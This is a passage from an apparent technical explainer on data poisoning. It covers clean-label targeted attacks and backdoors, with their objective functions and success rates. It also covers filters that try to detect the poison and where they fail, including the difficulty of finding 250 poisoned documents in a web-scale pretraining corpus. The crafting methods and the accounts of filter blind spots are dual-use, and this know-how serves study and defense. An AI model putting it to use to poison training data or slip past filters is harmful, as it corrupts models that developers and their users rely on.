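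Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer reuses a pretrained network and trains only a new last layer. They trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 ImageNet photographs and one poisoned photograph. They repeated this 1,099 times with a different target each time, and every attack succeeded. The classifier's median probability for the wrong answer was 99.6 percent. On average, accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 percent, and the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees.

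The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also had the same pretrained network as the developer.

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, one poisoned picture was no longer enough. The early layers changed so that the poisoned picture's representation moved back to its own class, while the target's stayed where it was, and the boundary barely moved. To keep the poisoned and target representations together, they blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30 percent opacity, into 50 different pictures and then optimised each one. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the attack made the network classify target birds as dogs about 60 percent of the time. However, the network started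 from pretrained weights, so the test didn't cover training from scratch. A 30 percent overlay is also hard to call a small change, although a person who didn't know the target might well miss it.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on knowing the developer's network, because another network may give the poisoned picture a representation far from the target's. Zhu and colleagues therefore surrounded the target's representation with those of several poisoned pictures in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). In the example with two numbers, the target is midway between the two poisoned signs, so any straight line with both signs on one side has the target on that side too. Likewise, in higher dimensions, a linear classifier that gives a set of points the same label also gives that label to everything in the region they enclose, called their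 convex hull.

With this method, the target usually ends up only just inside the region, because the attack gains nothing by moving it further in. A slightly different network can then put it outside. The bullseye polytope, which Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, introduced, aims for the centre instead. The attacker chooses *k* poisoned pictures *p*₁ to *p*ₖ that minimise

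Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(*t*) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *f*ᵢ(*p*ⱼ)‖² / ‖*f*ᵢ(*t*)‖²

while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The inner sum, divided by *k*, is the average of the poisoned pictures' representations, so the numerator is the squared distance from that average to the target. The outer sum runs over several stand-in networks, because the attacker doesn't know which network the developer will use. The denominator stops networks that produce large numbers from dominating the total.

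Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make networks classify pictures of frogs as ships. The networks had already been trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and only the last layer was retrained, on 500 others. With 5 poisoned pictures among the 500 (1 percent), the attack worked 42.5 percent of the time. With 10, it worked 57.75 percent of the time, compared with 51.25 percent for the older method. Most failures happened because some clean frog pictures in the fine-tuning set had representations close to the target's, which kept the decision boundary in place. When the stand-in networks had been trained on entirely different pictures than the developer's, the success rate fell to between 20 and 25 percent.

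A car's camera never takes exactly the same photograph of a stop sign twice, so an attack on one photograph has limited practical use. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's representation with the average representation of several pictures of the same object. In a test on a small dataset of cars, using five pictures from different angles made the attack work on about half of the angles it hadn't used, more than 16 percentage points better than with one picture. Using more pictures didn't require more poisoned examples.

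### Matching the gradient

Both attacks rely on a representation that exists before the developer starts training. When a model is trained from scratch, its parameters start at random values and the representation develops during training. Choosing the poisoned pictures is then a nested problem, because testing any set of them requires training a model on it. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated that training by simulating a few steps at a time, and it was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues estimated in *Witches' Brew* (2020) that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own attack, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

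The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the attacker could simply put the target in the dataset with the wrong label, its gradient would push the parameters towards the wrong answer. Gradient matching alters correctly labelled pictures so that they push the parameters the same way. It minimises

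*B* = 1 − ⟨*g*ₜ, *g*ₚ⟩ / (‖*g*ₜ‖ ‖*g*ₚ‖)

where *g*ₜ is the gradient for the target with the attacker's label, and *g*ₚ is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides out their lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. *B* is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

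With only two parameters, *g*ₜ might be (3, 4) and *g*ₚ might be (4, 3). Their dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 0.96 and *B* is 0.04. A training step of size 0.01 on the poisoned pictures changes the target's loss under the wrong label by about −0.01 × 24 = −0.24, which makes the wrong label more likely even though the target was never in the training data. If *g*ₚ were (4, −3), the dot product would be 0 and the step would have almost no effect on the target.

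Geiping and colleagues ignore the gradients' lengths because these vary greatly during training, so no fixed set of pictures could match them throughout. When they minimised the ordinary distance between the gradients instead, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91 to 61 percent.

They also proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the target's loss under the wrong label. The attacker can't guarantee this alignment, because *B* is computed for the parameters of one finished network, while the developer's model starts from random parameters and passes through many others during training. Experiments suggest that the alignment carries over anyway. In a poisoned run, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, whereas in a clean run it turned negative, as expected, because ordinary training teaches the model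 the correct answer.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time against ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from scratch with 1 percent of the data poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255. Accuracy on other pictures was about 92 percent with or without the poison. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time with 0.05 percent of the data poisoned and changes of up to 8, also from scratch. This is a rough estimate, since it comes from ten targets with one trained model each. The attack was weaker on Google's commercial training service, whose network the researchers didn't know. Even with changes of up to 32, the attacker's label came first in only one of five runs, though it was in the top five every time.

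### The attacks under equal conditions

These papers used different networks, targets and limits on pixel changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that tests the attacks under the same conditions, with 100 targets per test and pixel changes of at most 8. The poison rate was 1 percent on CIFAR-10 and, when training from scratch, 0.25 percent on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. The table gives the success rates that Aghakhani and colleagues report. In the column for a different network, the attacker prepared the poison on ResNet-18 and the developer used MobileNetV2.

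| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only, same network | CIFAR-10, last layer only, different network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 7% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Feature collision's success rate falls from 100 percent in the original paper to 22 percent in this benchmark, and all three attacks on the last layer do badly when the attacker has to guess the network. Gradient matching was the only attack that worked to any extent on CIFAR-10 when the network was trained from scratch, with an average success rate of 26 percent across three network designs. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of the benchmark, it reached 45 percent on the design used to prepare the poison and 8 percent on the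 least similar one. Preparing the poison on all three designs raised the average to about 41 percent. The bullseye polytope's 44 percent on TinyImageNet is surprising because the attack wasn't designed for training from scratch.

These results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from image classifiers that are small by current standards. They show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a model deployed today.

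### Backdoors with correct labels

A clean-label backdoor faces a different difficulty, which is that the model learns little from the sticker when the sign itself is enough to predict the label. In the simple classifier described earlier, each training example changes the sticker's weight by the step size times the error. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels it "speed limit 50", the classifier might give that label a probability of 0.02, so the error is 0.98. If the attacker puts the sticker on a real speed-limit sign, the classifier might already give the correct label a probability of 0.95, so the error is only 0.05 and the sticker's weight grows about a twentieth as much.

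Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that earlier clean-label backdoors exceeded 90 percent success on CIFAR-10 only when attackers poisoned about 70 percent of one class. Accuracy on that class then fell from 94 to around 85 percent, which a developer could easily notice.

Zeng and colleagues' solution was to compute the trigger instead of choosing an arbitrary one. Narcissus looks for a single pattern δ that minimises

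Σ *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *c*)

where the sum runs over example pictures *x* of the class *c* that the attacker wants the model to answer with, *f* is now a stand-in classifier and *L* is its loss. Adding δ to a picture of a bird makes the classifier more confident that it is a bird. The pattern therefore works as a strong feature of the class, one that training tends to pick up anyway, and a limit on its size keeps it faint. From the developer's own classes, the attacker needs examples of only that one. To train the stand-in, they also need other pictures related to the task, which for a face-recognition model could be photographs of people it won't have to recognise.

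All the victim models were trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned pictures out of 50,000 gave an attack success rate of 97 percent. On TinyImageNet, 50 out of 100,000 gave 86 percent. On a set of 12,454 photographs of celebrities' faces, 3 gave nearly 100 percent. A dirty-label attack with an ordinary patch reached 88 percent on CIFAR-10 with the same number of examples, but almost zero on the other two datasets. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, but Narcissus is an exception.

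However, the attacker has to alter the input at test time, and in these tests the pattern was three times as strong at that stage as in training. An attacker who can't alter the stop sign or the camera's image would still need a targeted attack that works without a trigger.

### Easy and hard targets

Most studies of targeted attacks choose targets at random and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that this average hides large differences. They used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes, and tested every attempt on eight newly trained models. The average success rate was 79 percent, but the attack succeeded on all eight models for 59 percent of the 900 picture-class combinations and less than 40 percent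 of the time for 17 percent of them.

They then looked for ways to predict the difference without running an attack. Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. The tester trains many clean models from different random starts, checks after every pass through the data whether each one classifies the picture correctly, and takes the share of correct answers:

EPA = (number of correct answers) / (*M* × *N*)

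The CIFAR-10 experiment used *M* = 100 models and *N* = 40 passes, so each picture was checked 4,000 times. A picture that the models classify correctly early and consistently has an EPA close to 1. A picture whose predicted label keeps changing has a lower EPA and is probably near a boundary that a little poison could move. On a plain car with an EPA of 0.9988, 22 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 90 percent on another car with an EPA of 0.68.

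For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 pictures that had the highest EPA with the 50 that had the lowest. For planes, gradient matching succeeded on 47 percent of attempts in the high group and 94 percent in the low group. Part of this gap may be artificial, because clean models already misclassify some low-EPA pictures, sometimes as the very class the attacker wants. The transfer-learning results are better evidence because they include only pictures that every clean model ended up classifying correctly. There, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 50 percent of the high-EPA pictures and 95 percent of the low-EPA ones, and feature collision succeeded on 1 percent and 28 percent.

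This record of training can show differences in vulnerability that a finished model's confidence does not. In one comparison, clean models were over 99 percent confident on two groups of planes, but the attack succeeded on 47 percent of the group with very high EPA and 91 percent of the group with somewhat lower EPA.

EPA is better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary pictures. Across 200 randomly chosen pictures from one class, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for the bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. It didn't reliably predict success on TinyImageNet, which Xu and colleagues attribute to models that hadn't learned the data well enough for their training record to be informative. A variant called the dominant prediction score counts the most frequent answer instead of the correct one, so it works on pictures without a known label, but its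 correlations were slightly weaker.

EPA also ignores which wrong answer the attacker wants, and this can matter a lot. Xu and colleagues' second measure, poisoning distance, uses the same gradient *g*ₜ that gradient matching imitates. It is the smallest step η at which moving a clean model's parameters from *w* to *w* − η*g*ₜ makes the model give the attacker's answer on the target. A larger step suggests a harder attack. A third measure estimates the minimum poison rate, which is the share of poisoned examples needed to hold the parameters at that distance against the pull of the clean data. There is a minimum because each poisoned example can exert only a limited pull.

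Both measures usually rank wrong answers correctly by how hard they are to induce, but the differences are small. For each of the ten true classes, the researchers compared the easiest wrong answer to induce with the hardest. Poisoning distance and the minimum poison rate each ranked the two correctly for eight classes. For planes, the average poisoning distance was 0.119 for the hardest answer and 0.105 for the easiest, while individual pictures varied by 0.03 to 0.04 around those averages. Poisoning distance is faster to compute, taking about a second per picture on a trained model, whereas EPA requires training a hundred models.

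Adding more poison helps little when the target is hard to attack. For the ten CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest EPA, raising the poison rate from 1 to 5 percent increased gradient matching's success rate from 64 to 73 percent. For the ten with the lowest EPA, a poison rate of just 0.1 percent gave 70 percent success.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its hardest targets. This makes sense if the attacker must hit one particular target, such as the sign at a certain junction. But an attacker who can use any of a thousand signs can calculate the same measures and choose an easy one, so a developer should worry about the easy targets too. The researchers also suggest extra checks for low-EPA inputs, which is sensible for inputs the developer already has but can't cover a photograph that only the attacker has seen.

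### What the defender sees

A developer who inspects the poisoned training set finds pictures with correct labels. In most of the experiments above, the attacker changed no pixel by more than 8 or 16 steps out of 255. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86 percent of the poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. Software that compares representations can do better, depending on the attack and on what the defender already knows.

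Testing the finished model doesn't help much either. The target is unlikely to be in the test set, and even if it were, one extra mistake on 10,000 pictures would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than the usual variation between two training runs on the same data. In the road-sign case, the only symptom would be a wrong reading of one stop sign. A developer who noticed it might still not suspect an attack, because the easiest targets are often pictures that clean models also sometimes get wrong.

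## How do filters look for poisoned examples, and what do they miss?

A filter scores every training example for how suspicious it is, and the developer removes the highest-scoring examples before training the final model. The best-known filters remove nearly all the poison when the poisoned examples are mislabeled and make up several percent of a class, but they do much worse on clean-label attacks. The mathematics behind one of these filters also explains why a few hundred poisoned documents are so hard to find in a web-sized corpus.

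### Checking labels and outliers

The simplest check compares each label with a classifier's prediction. The developer trains a classifier on half of the road-sign photographs, uses it to label the other half, and examines the photographs where the two labels differ. This works for random mislabelling but can fail on a backdoor, because there are poisoned photographs in both halves. A classifier trained on fifty stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit 50" may well give the other fifty the same label.

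Deep k-NN, a filter from 2020, compares an example's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in representation space. It should work well against feature collision, which moves a correctly labelled picture among pictures of another class in that space. In tests by Han and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures and pixel changes of up to 8, it found on average 34 of the pictures made by feature collision, 65 of those made by bullseye polytope and 19 of those made by gradient matching. The low figure for gradient matching is expected, because that attack isn't designed to move a picture's representation next to the target's.

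An outlier check ignores an example's neighbours and measures how far the example is from the average of its class. This is nearly useless on raw pixels, because ordinary photographs differ from each other far more than a small sticker changes any of them. It works better on a model's representations of the pictures, but simple measurements still fail there. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compared 5,000 clean pictures with 500 mislabelled ones containing a trigger. The lengths of the two groups' representations overlapped heavily, as did their positions along a randomly chosen direction. The groups separated only along one particular direction, which the filter has to find without knowing which pictures are poisoned.

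### Clustering each class

A backdoored classifier can label a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign because it recognises the features of a stop sign plus a sticker, whereas it labels a real speed-limit sign by recognising that sign's own features. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used this difference to build a filter that needs no trusted data.

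The developer trains a classifier on the suspect dataset and records each example's representation in the last hidden layer. For each class, the developer then reduces each representation to ten numbers and divides the results into two clusters using k-means, which chooses two centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three methods, starting with cluster size. A cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious, although clean classes sometimes split 70 to 30. They also used the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes but as low as 0.09 for a poisoned one, so no threshold separated the two perfectly. The most reliable method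 was to retrain without the suspect cluster and let the new classifier label it. In a test on handwritten zeros, the new classifier gave the poisoned cluster its supposed label 1 percent of the time and its true class 90 percent of the time. This method requires an extra training run for each suspect cluster.

One test of the filter used almost exactly the road-sign attack from the earlier examples, with a picture of a sticky note added to stop signs and their labels changed to "speed limit". The filter separated poisoned from clean signs perfectly when 15 or 33 percent of the class was poisoned. At 10 percent or less, the poisoning didn't create a backdoor. On handwritten digits, with a tenth of each class poisoned, the filter was 99.97 percent accurate, while clustering the raw pixels was 58.6 percent accurate.

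The filter also worked on a crude text backdoor. Chen and colleagues added a fixed signature to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative, so that these reviews made up a tenth of the negative class. The filter found all of them with no false alarms. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included the signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

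All these tests used a lot of poison, which makes the poison easier for k-means to separate. K-means splits the data in whichever way most reduces the mean squared distance to the nearest centre. If a share ε of a class is poisoned and the average poisoned representation is a distance Δ from the average clean one, splitting off the poison reduces this by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean points in half reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the cloud's standard deviation in the direction of the split. For the first reduction to be larger, the poison must be at least about 2.2 standard deviations away at a poison rate of 15 percent, about 8 at 1 percent and about 25 at 0.1 percent. If it is closer, k-means divides the clean signs by some natural difference, such as day and night, and the poison ends up scattered or in the larger cluster.

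Clustering can also fail to detect subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where the poisoned and clean representations don't separate well enough for clustering.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues looked for a direction instead of a cluster. Their filter also starts by training a network on the suspect data. Then, for each label:

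1. It computes the average representation *R̄* of all examples with that label and subtracts it from each one.
2. It finds the direction *v* along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector, which standard software computes quickly.
3. It gives each example *x* the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², the squared distance from the average along *v*.
4. It removes the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the developer's upper estimate of the number of poisoned examples.

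The developer then trains a new network from scratch on what is left. Since the developer doesn't know which class is poisoned, the filter removes the same number of pictures from every class. With an estimate of 500 and ten classes, it removes 7,500 pictures, nearly all of them clean.

In each run, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 pictures with a small mark and a wrong label to one class of CIFAR-10. The filter removed every poisoned picture in 9 of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the retrained network gave the attacker's answer on only 2 percent of marked pictures, compared with 1.2 percent for a network trained on clean data. The filter missed the most poison where the backdoor was weakest. The attack success rate before filtering was only 74 percent in that worst run, while the filter left no poison in the runs where the rate was above 95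 percent. One would expect this if the network has to represent the mark strongly to act on it.

The method also worked on a more varied class. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with cars, the filter found all the cars.

### How far apart the poison has to be

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the direction *v* separates the two groups:

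‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_clean and μ_poison are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the fraction of the class that is poisoned. If the condition holds, there is a cut-off along *v* with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples short of it. The clean examples beyond the cut-off could still be about as numerous as the poisoned ones, so the guarantee allows many false alarms.

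The ε appears because a small group contributes little to the variance. Poison at distance Δ adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the averages, the same quantity that determines what k-means does. The filter detects this direction only if the added variance is large compared with the natural variance σ². If the poison rate halves, Δ² has to roughly double to add the same variance. The factor 6 comes from the proof, and the version for a finite dataset uses 10. The researchers call their constants somewhat arbitrary.

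Taking the square root gives the required distance in standard deviations, √(6/ε). At a poison rate of 1 percent, this is √600, or about 24. At one in a million, roughly the rate if 250 documents are hidden among 260 million, it is √6,000,000, or about 2,450. For comparison, if a representation had 4,096 numbers that varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary documents would typically be about 90 apart.

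The poisoning rate ε is measured within each class, which helps the defender. If 100 of 100,000 road-sign photographs are poisoned and all of them are among 5,000 speed-limit signs, ε is 2 percent rather than 0.1 percent, and the required distance drops from 77 standard deviations to 17. Web text for pretraining has no labels that divide it into classes. A developer could group documents by topic instead, but an attacker could spread the poison over many topics.

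The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a filter may still catch poison that fails it. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, the poison was pictures of planes labelled as birds, and a rough calculation from Tran and colleagues' published statistics puts the two averages about 4 standard deviations apart. The condition requires about 8 at that poison rate, yet the filter removed 493 of the 500 planes. But that shortfall was modest, and a filter seems very unlikely to succeed in the same way when the gap is in the thousands.

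### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can also fail because the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose the representations of speed-limit signs have a standard deviation of 10 along the direction that tracks brightness and 1 in every other direction. If 1 percent of the signs are poisoned and lie 8 units from the rest in one of those other directions, the variance there rises from 1 to about 1.6. The variance along the brightness direction is 100, so the filter scores the signs by brightness and removes the brightest and darkest photographs.

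SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, rescales the representations before scoring examples. As Han and colleagues describe it, the filter estimates the mean and covariance of each class and uses them to stretch or shrink every direction to the same spread. It then scores examples along the directions that still stand out and removes the highest scorers. In the example, the variance of brightness shrinks to 1, so the poisoned direction has the largest variance, at 1.6.

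This only works if the estimates describe the clean signs alone. An ordinary covariance would include the poison, so the rescaling would shrink the variance in the poisoned direction to 1 as well, and the poison would no longer stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, which a small number of extreme points can't change much.

SPECTRE has had mixed results in other researchers' tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against a backdoor planted while a dataset was being compressed into a few synthetic pictures. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean pictures of house numbers, but its accuracy on the STL10 dataset never exceeded 50 percent, even though the researchers gave it the right class to check.

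### What changes when the labels are right

These three filters depend on the trigger being important to the network's predictions. A network learns to rely on a sticker much less from a correctly labelled speed-limit sign than from a stop sign mislabelled as one, so an attacker who keeps the labels correct makes the attack somewhat weaker but harder to detect.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures filter on an attack whose poisoned pictures have correct labels and show no trigger. The poisoned class had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers ran the filter on the class they knew was poisoned and let it flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, it flagged no poisoned pictures, and in the best case it found almost half. Picking 135 pictures at random would have found about 17, so for most pairs the filter did worse than chance. The poisoned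 pictures were presumably closer to the middle of the class than many clean ones.

### Starting from a few confirmed examples

The filters described so far all rely on a guess about what poison looks like. SAGE, a 2026 method by Han and colleagues, instead uses a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned or clean. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

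Training a classifier on 22 pictures would be hopeless, because it would simply memorise them. SAGE instead trains a network on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar representations to pictures of the same kind. It never adjusts this network to the suspect data. Each suspect picture *i* then gets the score

Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ)*g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ)

where *j* runs over the confirmed pictures, *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the two representations, *g*ⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the picture if the score is at least 0.5.

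If τ is 13, one of the values Han and colleagues report, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all twenty clean ones scores 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is only 0.7, it scores 0.27 and stays. Because the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones, SAGE removes a picture only if it is clearly more similar to the poisoned ones.

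Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks, three of them targeted. For each targeted attack on CIFAR-10, they made 500 poisoned pictures, changing pixel values by up to 8, and repeated the test 20 times. On average, the filter SAGE found 490 of the feature-collision pictures, all 500 of the bullseye-polytope pictures and 482 of the gradient-matching pictures. It removed between 844 and 995 pictures in total, up to half of them clean. Without a filter, feature collision succeeded in 15 percent of trials, bullseye polytope in 100 percent and gradient matching in 75 percent. With SAGE, the first two never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most once in 20 trials. EPIC, a filter that drops examples with isolated gradients during training, removed over 19,000 pictures in the gradient-matching test, including 58 of the 500 poisoned ones.

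Filtering may not account for all of the fall in attack success. In the gradient-matching test, accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped from 94.9 percent without a filter to 89.8 percent with SAGE, although SAGE removed only about 360 clean pictures out of 49,500. Accuracy fell just as much with Deep k-NN, which removed only 205 pictures in all. Something besides the filtering probably differed between the protected and unprotected runs, and it may have weakened the attack too. This problem doesn't affect the counts of poisoned pictures found.

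On TinyImageNet, SAGE found 126 of the 250 pictures poisoned by the bullseye-polytope attack. The attack's success rate fell from 30 to 10 percent, so a filter that misses some poisoned pictures can still be useful if the attack needs most of them to work.

The other four attacks were backdoors, again with 500 poisoned pictures, all in one class. One was Narcissus, and the other three were versions of Wicked Oddities, which picks the pictures in a class that are most useful to poison and combines them with older triggers. The table gives attack success rates after filtering and retraining.

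| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended picture | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, faint waves | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

The older filters beat SAGE on Narcissus, though they reduced accuracy more, and activation clustering did nothing against the other three attacks. Narcissus may be easier to find because its trigger is a strong feature of the class, which would make the poisoned pictures extreme examples of that class. SAGE performed more evenly across the attacks, but a backdoor that works a third or nearly half of the time after filtering is still a serious problem.

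The main difficulty with SAGE is finding the first two poisoned examples. Suppose a developer inspects random pictures from a dataset where 1 percent are poisoned, and misses 86 percent of the poisoned ones, as the professional annotators mentioned earlier did. The developer would need to inspect about 1,400 pictures to find two. If only one picture in a million were poisoned, they would need to inspect about 14 million. The method makes more sense after an incident, when investigators already have some poisoned examples.

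SAGE's results also depend on how the clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from every class, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean pictures, up from around 200. They didn't test what happens if a poisoned picture gets into the clean set by mistake. Other filters that rely on trusted data are very sensitive to this. In earlier work that Han and colleagues cite, one poisoned picture among 100 trusted ones made a filter worse than guessing. At a poison rate of 1 percent, a random set of 100 pictures has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one poisoned picture. Han and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who deliberately makes the poisoned pictures unlike each other, which would test the assumption that two examples are enough to recognise the rest.

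### Three detectors that failed on a finished model

A developer who downloads a trained model may not have the training data to filter. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) tried to work out from the model alone which class a backdoor makes it predict. They used a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small set of extra parameters that developers normally use to fine-tune a large model with less compute while its original parameters stay fixed.

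One method generates synthetic pictures that the model confidently assigns to each class, briefly trains an adapter on them, and measures how large the adjustment is and how closely it aligns with the model's existing parameters. A class with a dirty-label backdoor needs an unusually small, well-aligned adjustment because the model already has a shortcut to it. At a poison rate of 20 percent, the method identified the backdoored class in 86.7 percent of tests on dirty-label backdoors.

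The detector failed on the Narcissus attack, where it ranked the right class first for only one of four network designs. Arazzi and Nocera then built three more detectors to look for any trace that a clean-label backdoor might leave, and all three failed.

The first method searched, for each class, for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign other pictures to that class. In a model with an ordinary patch backdoor, the attacked class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. In the Narcissus models, every class had a pattern of 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024 that worked about 96 percent of the time. The attacked class had the sixth-smallest pattern of the ten classes in one network and the ninth-smallest in another.

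The second detector used the direction of the adapter's adjustment. Its alignment was unusually high with dirty-label backdoors and unusually low in the Narcissus models, so the researchers tried flagging both extremes. The Narcissus class was only 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations from the average class, while one class in a clean model was 2.08 away by chance. Flagging both extremes also made the detector worse at catching ordinary attacks. Its success rate at naming the target of a patch backdoor fell from 86 to 29 percent, and clean models looked more suspicious than backdoored ones.

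The third detector averaged its measurements over three ways of generating the synthetic pictures, in the hope that a real trace would persist and noise would cancel out. In one network, the three measurements for the attacked class were −1.02, 0.74 and −0.57, which average to −0.28, so the apparent trace had been noise.

Arazzi and Nocera give one explanation for all three failures. A dirty-label backdoor has to connect one class's pictures to another class's label, and that connection is visible in the parameters. A clean-label backdoor needs no such connection because it strengthens something that already counts as evidence for the class. Three failures on a single attack don't prove that no detector would work, but other methods did no better. When Arazzi and Nocera ran three published detectors on Narcissus, two never identified the right class and the third did so for only one of four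 network designs. Newer work often doesn't address clean-label attacks. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) identify with over 90 percent accuracy which models that answer questions about pictures are backdoored, but their main tests cover attacks that change the labels.

*LoRA as Oracle* also shows why a filter's high score at a high poison rate is weak evidence that it would catch a careful attacker, who poisons less data. If an attacker relabels pictures until a fifth of a ten-class dataset is poison for one class, that class holds about 28 percent of the data, and anybody can find it by counting labels. Arazzi and Nocera note that spectral signatures and activation clustering do no better than this count at naming the class. Their own method found the attacked class in 96 percent of CIFAR-10 models at a poison rate of 20 percent, when they let it name several candidates, and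 in 42 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

### 250 documents among 260 million

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that is far better than any of those above. It catches 99 percent of the poison and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of clean documents. It then flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

0.001 × 259,999,750 ≈ 260,000 clean documents

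About one flagged document in 1,050 is poisoned. The filter flags about 260,000 documents even in a corpus with no poison, so the developer can't tell from the number of flagged documents whether anyone attacked.

This matters less if the aim is only to train a safe model, because the developer can discard everything the filter flagged and lose only a thousandth of the corpus. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor already failed with 100 poisoned documents. But a filter for unusual text would probably remove a disproportionate share of rare languages, old spelling and computer output. An attacker who expected the filter could also plant 25,000 documents so that 250 got through. Those 25,000 would still be only about 0.01 percent of the corpus.

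To find out whether there was an attack, or who was behind it, the developer needs a second check. This check covers just the flagged documents, so even if it costs a thousand times as much per document as the first filter, it only doubles the total cost. If it has the same error rates as the first filter and its mistakes are independent, it leaves about 245 poisoned documents and 260 clean ones, few enough to read in a week.

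A second filter will often wrongly flag the same clean documents as the first, so it removes fewer of them than it would if the two filters' errors were independent. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of the clean documents that reach it, 26,000 remain alongside the 245 poisoned ones. Human readers make different mistakes, but checking everything the first filter flagged, at a minute per document, would take one person about two years of full-time work, and they may not recognise the poison. The second check is most useful if it tests something different, such as where the document came from or whether training on it changes a model's behaviour.

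No published result in these tests comes close to the assumed filter. SAGE found at least 96 percent of the targeted poison on CIFAR-10 and wrongly removed between 0.7 and 1 percent of clean pictures. At that false positive rate, a filter would wrongly remove between 1.8 and 2.6 million clean documents from the web corpus. Crude poison is a partial exception because documents with long stretches of gibberish have very high perplexity. A filter that needs little compute could probably catch most of them, but it would also remove plenty of harmless gibberish and wouldn't help with poison that reads like ordinary writing.

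### Tracing back from a failure

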